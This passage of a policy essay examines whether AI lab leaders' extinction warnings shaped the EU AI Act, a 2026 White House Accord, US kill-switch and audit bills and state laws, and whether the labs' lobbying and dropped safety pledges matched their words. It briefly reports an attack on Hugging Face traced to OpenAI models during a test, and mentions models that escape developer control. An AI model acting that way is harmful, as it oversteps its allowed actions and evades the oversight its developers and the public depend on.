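The history of the EU AI Act doesn't fit Kayser-Bril's account, in which AI executives talked about extinction to weaken the law. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Its draft regulated AI mainly by use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring, credit and policing, and had almost nothing on general-purpose models. In May 2023, European Parliament committees approved new duties for the companies that make these models, and the full Parliament adopted them on June 14. The committees voted before the statement on extinction risk came out, so ChatGPT is more likely to have prompted the new duties.

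In a September 2023 speech, Ursula von der Leyen echoed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk and praised voluntary rules. She also called the AI Act a blueprint for the world and urged its quick adoption. Kayser-Bril says the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the statement, but they only signed it.

The most serious attempt to weaken the Act in the following months came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and asked for codes of conduct instead. They argued that strict rules would hurt European companies trying to catch up. Negotiators still reached a deal in December, which kept strict rules for AI used in hiring, credit and policing, and required developers of the most powerful models to test them and report serious incidents. The Act was therefore tougher on companies like OpenAI at the end of 2023 than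 in the Commission's draft.

The Commission later moved to weaken the law. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, which deal with discrimination and other present harms. These are the kind of rules Kayser-Bril worried would suffer. But the Commission said the delay was needed to simplify rules and help European companies compete. The proposal also came two years after von der Leyen's speech, when lab leaders were talking mostly about AI's benefits. Concern about economic competition explains both attempts to weaken the Act better than fear of extinction does. At most, fear of extinction plausibly helped keep the rules on the most powerful models.

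### Trump's answer to the warnings of 2026

The US government was already discussing rules for the most advanced models before Amodei called for a slowdown. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on August 4, 2026, the White House brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to end confusion about how the government would regulate such models. The attack on Hugging Face had happened in July.

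Amodei's essay, published on September 12, included a proposal as well as a warning. The New Indian Express reported that Hassabis, who had by then left his job running Google DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist, thought the essay "points towards the right path forward". Altman and Musk also supported it. This was the first time since 2023 that the leaders of the main American AI companies had publicly agreed on the need for more caution.

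Two days later Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) quotes him asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Advocates find the executives more believable because they call for regulation that could hurt their own companies, but Trump took this as a sign that something else must be going on. The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own* quotes his claim of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, which he said pleased only China. He also accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

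Trump also claimed that his administration already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, but he didn't say which powers he meant. If he was right, Congress would have less need to pass new laws.

Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, observed that Trump had put fear of AI on the same list as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated psychological operation ("psyop") tied to the coming elections. Republican politicians who took the warnings seriously now had to contradict the president, which probably made it harder for them to support a law.

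Trump had opposed regulation since returning to office, so the warnings didn't turn him against it, but they did prompt him to attack the idea of extinction directly and make the issue a test of loyalty. Basu also thinks Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the calls for safety as an attempt to take it from him.

Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, gave a milder explanation of what Trump meant. He told reporters that people keep predicting everyone will be dead in ten years, and said "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years. That's a hoax" (Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*). Jacob Coxon had given the end of the decade as a date, but Amodei's essay gave none. A dated prediction is easier to mock than a risk, so Johnson could dismiss Coxon's timetable without answering Amodei's argument about self-improving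 AI.

Johnson proposed that Trump and the executives "go in a big room, close the door and sort this out", according to Salon's *“Hoax”: Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026). Two weeks later, they did something similar.

### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document on the most advanced models. The executives were Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were among those who attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

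The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) sets out:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and ensures that they don't break into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
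- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement.

The Accord includes the outside evaluators Amodei had asked for in his September essay, but not the slowdown or the government-enforced safety standards he had also asked for. Huang and Zuckerberg, who had played down the danger, could sign because nothing in the Accord depends on believing that AI might kill everyone. The promise about breaking into computers clearly reflects that summer's incidents.

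Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. The government doesn't appoint the auditors, and the companies are supposed to work out common standards among themselves (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

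The Accord could still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter, a law firm, warns that regulators could treat a broken promise as a deceptive business practice, or as misleading investors if the company is publicly traded. Courts and insurers might also come to treat the four layers as the normal standard of care, even for companies that never signed. According to the Accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. An executive order that Trump signed the same day imposed no duties on companies and mainly directed federal agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

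The administration followed up on October 4, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the Treasury secretary as members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). On December 3 the companies that signed the AI accord met with officials and agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They only "aim" to have their board committees meet by that January date (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

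The Accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, and the warnings plausibly affected its timing. They can't be the whole explanation, because the White House had been talking to the same companies since at least August, and the attack on Hugging Face also gave it a reason to act. Without the warnings, the government might have reached a similar agreement later, perhaps with less pressure to include outside auditors.

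The talks between the United States and China have even less to do with the warnings. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei had called for cooperation with authoritarian governments earlier that month, but IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reported that official talks on AI had already resumed in May, for the first time since 2024.

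### Bills in Congress and the November elections

Congress had proposals ready by September but little time to pass them. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but no quick way to do it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump's opposition as an obstacle to consensus.

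The AI Kill Switch Act is the clearest case of an event leading to a bill. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the 2023 statement, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had been behind the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most expensive AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident and impose fines of $20 million a day on a company that refused. Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed his own kill-switch bill in September.

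Lieu's bill shows how a crisis can make officials act before their proposal fits the problem. The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies to systems a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, with a model it hadn't released.

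The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, grew out of a draft from June 2026, before the attack. It would require outside audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill came after the executives' warnings but goes well beyond anything they asked for.

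*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won large majorities in both chambers in November, at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of electricity prices. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centers. WilmerHale reports that candidates in both parties campaigned on electricity bills, job losses and children's use of chatbots. If talk of extinction had distracted voters from ordinary harms, we would expect candidates to have said less about those harms.

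The executives' warnings may have had more effect on the details of new bills than on the election results. In November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors, outlined a version that would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, the first reason Amodei gave for slowing down. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Coxon had also warned about self-improving AI, so the idea may not have come from Amodei.

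By the start of December, Congress had passed none of these safety bills. The AI measure most likely to pass soon would limit sales of advanced chips to China, and members of both parties wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill. It gained support largely because of a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. The limits would affect racing between countries, but people could support them without fearing extinction.

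Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills and most laws need 60 votes in the Senate. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) therefore expects hearings to come before laws. House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, but the request is not legally binding.

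### State laws

U.S. states passed the country's first binding rules on catastrophic risk from AI. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The state can fine companies up to $1 million per violation.

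California passed this law while Altman and Amodei were talking more about AI's promise than its dangers. The law grew out of a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He then asked a group of academics to study the subject, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, used their report to write a narrower one. Kingdon expects proposals to develop this way, with specialists reworking an idea until it is politically feasible.

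The 2023 statement is indirectly linked to the bill that Newsom vetoed. Publicity around the statement had made the Center for AI Safety far better known, and the center's political arm co-sponsored the bill. The executives' signatures plausibly helped the center get lawmakers in Sacramento to listen, but Wiener and the academics did most of the work that followed.

The National Law Review predicts that the laws of California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will continue to set the minimum requirements for companies, although not all of these laws concern catastrophes. Democrats in Congress mostly want federal rules that states can go beyond. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Lieu told industry that it could have one federal law or 50 state laws, a choice that gives companies that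 dislike the state laws a reason to accept a federal one.

### Whether the warnings favored voluntary rules

The table brings together the main outcomes. "Officials' words" refers to whether the officials responsible connected their action to the warnings.

| Outcome | Does it bind companies? | Officials' words | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | No | Talks began before the statement | ChatGPT |
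| Britain's institute and the Bletchley summit, 2023 | No | Sunak quoted the statement and credited experts | Scientists' signatures, ChatGPT |
| Biden's order, October 2023 | It required some reports until Trump revoked it | It targeted cyberattacks and biological weapons | ChatGPT, earlier work in agencies |
| EU AI Act, agreed December 2023 | Yes | Von der Leyen quoted the statement | A draft from 2021, ChatGPT |
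| California's law, September 2025 | Yes | No direct link to the executives | An earlier bill and an expert report |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Trump had called the warnings a hoax | The attack on Hugging Face, talks since August |
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | No | No direct link to the executives | Talks resumed in May |

The evidence that company leaders' warnings had an effect is strongest for Britain's institute and the agenda at Bletchley, though the scientists deserve a large share of the credit there. It is weaker for the timing of the Accord and its outside auditors. The warnings may have helped keep the rules on powerful models in the EU AI Act, but they mostly coincided with the other outcomes rather than causing them.

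The outcomes most closely linked to the warnings are voluntary, while the binding laws have longer histories that did not begin with the warnings. A government can announce a voluntary agreement in weeks, but a law usually takes years. Almost anything that follows a warning within a few months will therefore be voluntary, even if the warning also makes a binding law more likely later. For this reason, the pattern does not prove that the warnings steer governments toward self-regulation, as critics could argue.

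To show that the warnings favored voluntary rules, critics would need a case where a voluntary agreement replaced a law that was otherwise likely to pass. The EU passed its law after von der Leyen praised voluntary rules, and California passed one after the companies had made their commitments to the White House. Congress wasn't close to passing a law in 2023. The best candidate is September 2026, when House Democrats were asking to cancel a recess and pass a law, but Johnson preferred self-regulation. Johnson controlled the House schedule and Trump could veto a bill, however, so a law was unlikely with or without the Accord.

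The new Congress will be a better test of whether the warnings lead to laws. Under the dates set on December 3, the companies should have auditors and internal standards in place by the end of January 2027, just as Democratic committees begin work on binding rules. Lawmakers could write the Accord's four layers into law, as its text suggests, or opponents of regulation could cite those layers as a reason not to pass a law.

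## Whether the companies' lobbying and pledges matched their words

While governments decided what to do, the companies tried to influence them. A company that fears its own product can support strict bills, help elect the politicians who write them, and keep promises that slow it down. If it does the opposite, its leader's warnings are harder to believe.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, so an insincere speaker would make it too. A costly signal is a sacrifice that a sincere actor would be more willing to make than an insincere one. Expense alone doesn't make an act a good signal. If a $50 million safety laboratory attracts recruits and customers worth $100 million, a company that cares nothing about safety would build one too.

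An example with invented numbers shows how much each kind of evidence should move us. Suppose we start at even odds that a lab leader sincerely fears extinction. A sincere leader warns the public with probability 0.9. An insincere one, who wants publicity or a contented staff, warns with probability 0.6. Once he has warned, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that he is sincere:

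0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

Then he gets a chance to do something costly, such as backing a law that would hurt his company. A sincere leader does it with probability 0.4 and an insincere one with probability 0.1. If he does it, our estimate rises to 86 percent:

0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.86

If he passes up the chance, the estimate falls back to where it began:

0.6 × 0.6 / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.50

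With these numbers, a leader who declines to make the sacrifice exactly cancels the evidence from his warning. Declining doesn't show that he is lying, because 60 percent of sincere leaders decline too. More warnings would add little evidence of sincerity, since a leader who warns once for publicity will probably do it again. If we treated ten warnings as independent evidence, we would be 98 percent confident that he was sincere, which is far too high.

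A leader could also be sincere about the danger and still make it worse. In written testimony to the Senate, Amodei (2023) argued that the best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop them and to warn others. A leader who believes this might keep racing even at a loss because he thinks the outcome depends on him, whereas a cynic would stop once racing was no longer profitable.

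### OpenAI on binding rules

On May 16, 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses. He signed the statement on extinction risk two weeks later.

In June 2023, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials for lighter rules. The lobbying began before the Senate hearing. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Officials had been considering treating all general-purpose models as high risk, which would have brought heavy legal obligations. The text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 didn't do so, and TIME found that some of its wording resembled OpenAI's proposals.

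These positions are consistent, because GPT-3 posed no threat of human extinction. But the license would have applied mostly to models nobody had built yet, while the European rules would have applied to products OpenAI was about to sell in Europe. Within days of warning that OpenAI might leave Europe, Altman said it had no plans to go. A company that wanted to look responsible with little sacrifice would have taken the same positions, and so would one that sincerely believed only future models were dangerous.

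Altman's later change of position is harder to explain this way. On May 8, 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a company releases a powerful model would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House to protect companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Chinese competition looked stronger by 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, and Altman may have concluded that a license would only hold back the United States. However, he knew in 2023 that China was developing AI. Asking for licenses also carried little political risk in 2023, when senators welcomed his proposal and had no bill ready to enact it, but in 2025 it would have annoyed an administration that OpenAI wanted to work with.

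OpenAI was proposing legislation again by late 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Amodei's plan was more detailed and had firmer limits than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

### The companies and state laws

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued a developer over catastrophic harm. Google, OpenAI and Meta fought the bill, according to Obsolete, which concluded that most of the industry doesn't want regulation, whatever its leaders have said. OpenAI argued that the federal government should write such rules, though Congress was not close to doing so. Hassabis had signed the statement on extinction risk in 2023, but he didn't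 control the lobbying of Google, DeepMind's parent company.

More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publicly asked Newsom to sign the bill. Musk wrote that California should probably pass it, although it would have covered xAI. His endorsement is better evidence of concern than his warnings are, but it took only a post, and xAI was still behind the companies the bill would have burdened most.

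Anthropic took a middle position. It asked for amendments, and after the legislature made many of them, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that he'd had "mixed feelings" because a fixed list of requirements tends to miss the risks that matter. He said this had happened with Anthropic's own voluntary policy, where unimportant requirements could take up 95 percent of the compliance work.

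Before the legislature's final vote, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the narrower disclosure law that Newsom signed in 2025. OpenAI didn't, and asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they already followed certain federal or European arrangements. Anthropic's support is weak evidence of its sincerity, because it was already publishing most of what the law requires, and the new burden fell mainly on companies that disclosed less.

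Anthropic's position on a federal bill that year caused it more political trouble. Republicans had put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's main budget bill. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill, which irritated White House officials at a time when other AI companies wanted closer ties with them. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* describes Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as the ban's most aggressive backers and says much of the industry followed them. States that refused to comply would have lost access to $500 million in new federal money for internet connections. States that took the money and then broke the rules would have risked their share of a $42.5 billion fund. The Senate voted 99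 to 1 to remove the ban.

A company without real concerns about AI could have stayed quiet and let others fight the ban, so Anthropic's opposition fits the definition of a costly signal better than anything its rivals did on state laws. But a reputation for safety also helps Anthropic sell to cautious businesses.

Companies can also leave unpopular lobbying to trade groups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed a broad AI law in Connecticut in 2026 and asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it. The group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's assumptions about productivity and how fast businesses adopt AI.

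### Political spending

Executives and companies have also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It began with more than $100 million in commitments and wanted a single set of light national rules for AI. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored his state's law on catastrophic AI risk. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump.

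The money was the couple's own, not OpenAI's. But Brockman co-signed the company's 2023 post on governing superintelligence, and in November 2026 he and Altman wrote that people must remain in control of the future. Spending against a legislator because he wrote a safety law is hard to reconcile with those statements, unless Brockman thinks such laws do nothing for safety.

Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to support Trump, whose party had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. He had many other reasons to back Trump, so the spending reveals little about his views on extinction, though it suggests he ranked the danger below other things he wanted. Meta, whose leaders never signed the extinction statement, has put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PACs to elect state politicians friendly to the AI industry.

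In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards (it is unrelated to the London polling firm Public First). Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors the same month, so the donation was less than 0.1% of that new money. The donation probably hurt the company more politically than financially, because it put Anthropic in open opposition to donors with good access to the White House.

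The most expensive stand any of these companies took was over military use of AI, not extinction. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude without limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration responded in February 2026 by banning the company from the Pentagon. This is good evidence that Anthropic will give up business for a principle. Amodei's own example is less persuasive. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had funded years of research into what happens inside AI models, that this work had no commercial value for roughly its first four years, and that the company had published all of it. But a small research team costs little compared with training models, and it attracts scientists whom an insincere company would also want to hire.

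### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's draft bill

Alongside Amodei's June 2026 essay calling for mandatory testing, his company, Anthropic, published a detailed framework. Its rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. Anthropic wanted Congress to override state laws only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposed.

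On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic confirmed the draft was its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill was weaker than the framework in several ways. By the end of November, Amodei had published a third set of proposals, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarizes.

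| | June framework and essay | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private groups that the government authorizes and inspects | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Government agencies or licensed outsiders |
| Who can block a model | The government, with protections against political abuse | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department makes the case | The government, under set conditions, including before training |
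| When | The model poses unacceptable risks in one of four areas | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | The model's capabilities pass a limit and its safeguards haven't kept up |
| State laws | Overridden only by an equally strong federal law | Overridden on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | States can go further than the federal minimum |

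Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill already before the House. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, noted that the draft set no standards for evaluators. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court that owed no deference to it or to the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

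Calvin also thought the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. The draft barred every other federal agency from suspending a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and Hashim reads it as also barring state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. He also says the Commerce Department could never update the rules, so only Congress could strengthen them. But he thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape their developer's control, and AI that automates AI research. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had done.

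Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic was soon on the defensive. The company promised to rewrite the section on state laws, saying its wording was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, wrote that the draft put the June framework into legal language and left out things Anthropic would still like to see. He said the risk thresholds came from California law and defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model could be abused.

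Anthropic had reason to worry that officials would abuse their power, since in June the government had forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A company could sincerely fear extinction and also fear giving this administration a new power over it. The June essay had already asked for protection against political favoritism, so a court hearing fits with what Amodei had said. Fear of abuse doesn't explain why evaluators could certify themselves, since standards for evaluators would bind every company and give officials no power to single out Anthropic.

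Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that lawmakers will treat a company's draft as its opening request and expect to settle for less, so Anthropic's draft was a strange starting point if it wanted a stronger law. He also rejects Cimino's comparison with emergency orders on workplace safety, because some mistakes with advanced AI would be impossible to undo. He wants officials to be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterward.

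The strongest defense is that Anthropic thought a modest bill could pass. In October Republicans still controlled Congress, and Cimino noted that some members were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't limit regulation. But the draft didn't meet Anthropic's own standard for overriding state laws, because it was weaker than the framework Anthropic had published four months earlier.

Amodei's position in November was much stricter. He wanted federal rules to be a minimum and companies to remain liable for damage even when they follow the rules. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that nobody should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. By then Democrats had won both chambers, and on November 19 Representative Trahan had outlined a version of the FRONTIER Act that left stronger state laws in place.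 Accepting such laws was therefore a much smaller sacrifice for Anthropic in late November than it would have been in October. His other November proposals, such as limits on training, go beyond both versions of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan had described, and they would be a sacrifice if Anthropic's lobbyists push for them as hard as they pushed the draft.

### How well companies kept their promises

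Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the White House had collected since 2023. They used a detailed rubric for each commitment and gave points for what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17 percent on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

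The scores measure how much companies disclose, not how safe they are, so a company may protect its weights well but lose points for not publishing how, while one with a good publications team can score highly and still cut corners. OpenAI's record shows how public statements can differ from practice. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The team broke up in May 2024 after its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

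For its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of outside experts to grade seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while xAI and Meta each received a D. None of the companies scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so we should expect harsh grades, but its ranking matches other evidence. For example, Elon Musk had warned about extinction for longer than any other lab leader, and his company xAI promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It had only a draft by then and published the finished version in August.

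Google signed the same promise. In 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and 60 British legislators accused the company of breaking the promise. Google said it had kept its commitments.

Anthropic's best-known promise, made in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, was to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. The company dropped that pledge in a revision that took effect on February 24, 2026. It now expects to delay development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and thinks the risk of catastrophe is serious.

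Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping some of its safety commitments. It said that evidence about how dangerous a model is had proved ambiguous, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also said that governments had moved toward competition and away from safety rules, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards without the rest of the industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors raced ahead. The company kept some duties, including regular public reports on the risks of its models, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

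Kaplan's argument could be correct. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that rivals might not pause, and it made the promise anyway and benefited from the praise. A pledge to pause requires almost no sacrifice while the models are weak, but keeping it gets harder as they approach the threshold. An insincere company would abandon the pledge at that stage, but so would a sincere one that had misjudged how much it would have to give up. Announcing the change was at least better than quietly breaking the promise.

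The change also counts against the hope that good practices spread from company to company. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety policy to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic, which says it leads a "race to the top," also made its commitments depend on what competitors do.

Amodei now gives the best argument against relying on such promises. In November, InfoCom reports, he welcomed the White House Accord but wrote that even one company retreating from its voluntary commitments can put the public in danger. He also proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days. We'd expect this difference from a company that is willing to accept a long delay if its rivals do too, but only a short one if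 they don't.

### Tobacco in 1954 and genetic engineering in 1974

Tobacco companies offer an older example of public concern from the people responsible for a danger. After meeting at the Plaza Hotel in December 1953, American tobacco companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers on January 4, 1954. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to help pay for research and to cooperate with public health officials. They also said they believed their products were not harmful. The statement did not commit them to changing their cigarettes or selling fewer, and the industry's own committee handed out the research money. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

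In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria, where it could multiply. Berg had already postponed one of his experiments after another scientist raised concerns. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the moratorium until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The next year the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American biology, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

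The biologists who signed Berg's letter named the experiments they would stop doing, so their colleagues could notice if somebody broke the agreement. They were among those who would lose by the restraint they asked for. They also set up a way for the moratorium to end, which made it easier to accept. The cigarette companies promised concern and research, which nobody could prove they had failed to deliver. Lab leaders, unlike the tobacco companies, admit the danger, but the 2023 statement, like the *Frank Statement*, commits its signatories to nothing. Anthropic's original pledge to pause was closer to Berg's letter, because it specified what the company would stop doing and when.

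The biologists also had a much easier task. In their small field, nearly everyone knew everyone else, and they gave up some months of work and perhaps the chance to publish first. Nobody had yet founded an industry on their technique, and a public agency could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. AI companies have raised billions of dollars on the promise of better models, and no single funder can stop them all. Berg and his colleagues might have failed under these conditions, and some lab leaders might have managed a moratorium in the biologists' position.

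People who sincerely warn of a danger can also resist laws that would bind them. When Congress considered bills to regulate recombinant DNA in 1977, many biologists lobbied against them, and none passed. By then they could point to experiments suggesting that they had overestimated the danger. AI company leaders who oppose binding rules have no comparable evidence, because the models they warn about don't exist yet.

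## Whether any company slowed down

A company can slow down by improving its models more slowly than it did last year, or more slowly than it could if it tried its hardest. Altman and Amodei have promised only the second. On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei told CNBC that AI's help with building AI was like giving someone used to driving at 60 miles an hour a car that could do 200. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* quotes him as saying that Anthropic might "only drive at 90 miles an hour" and spend the rest of the gain on building its models the right way. At that speed, Anthropic would still be improving its models faster than before.

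### From the 2023 statement to the summer of 2026

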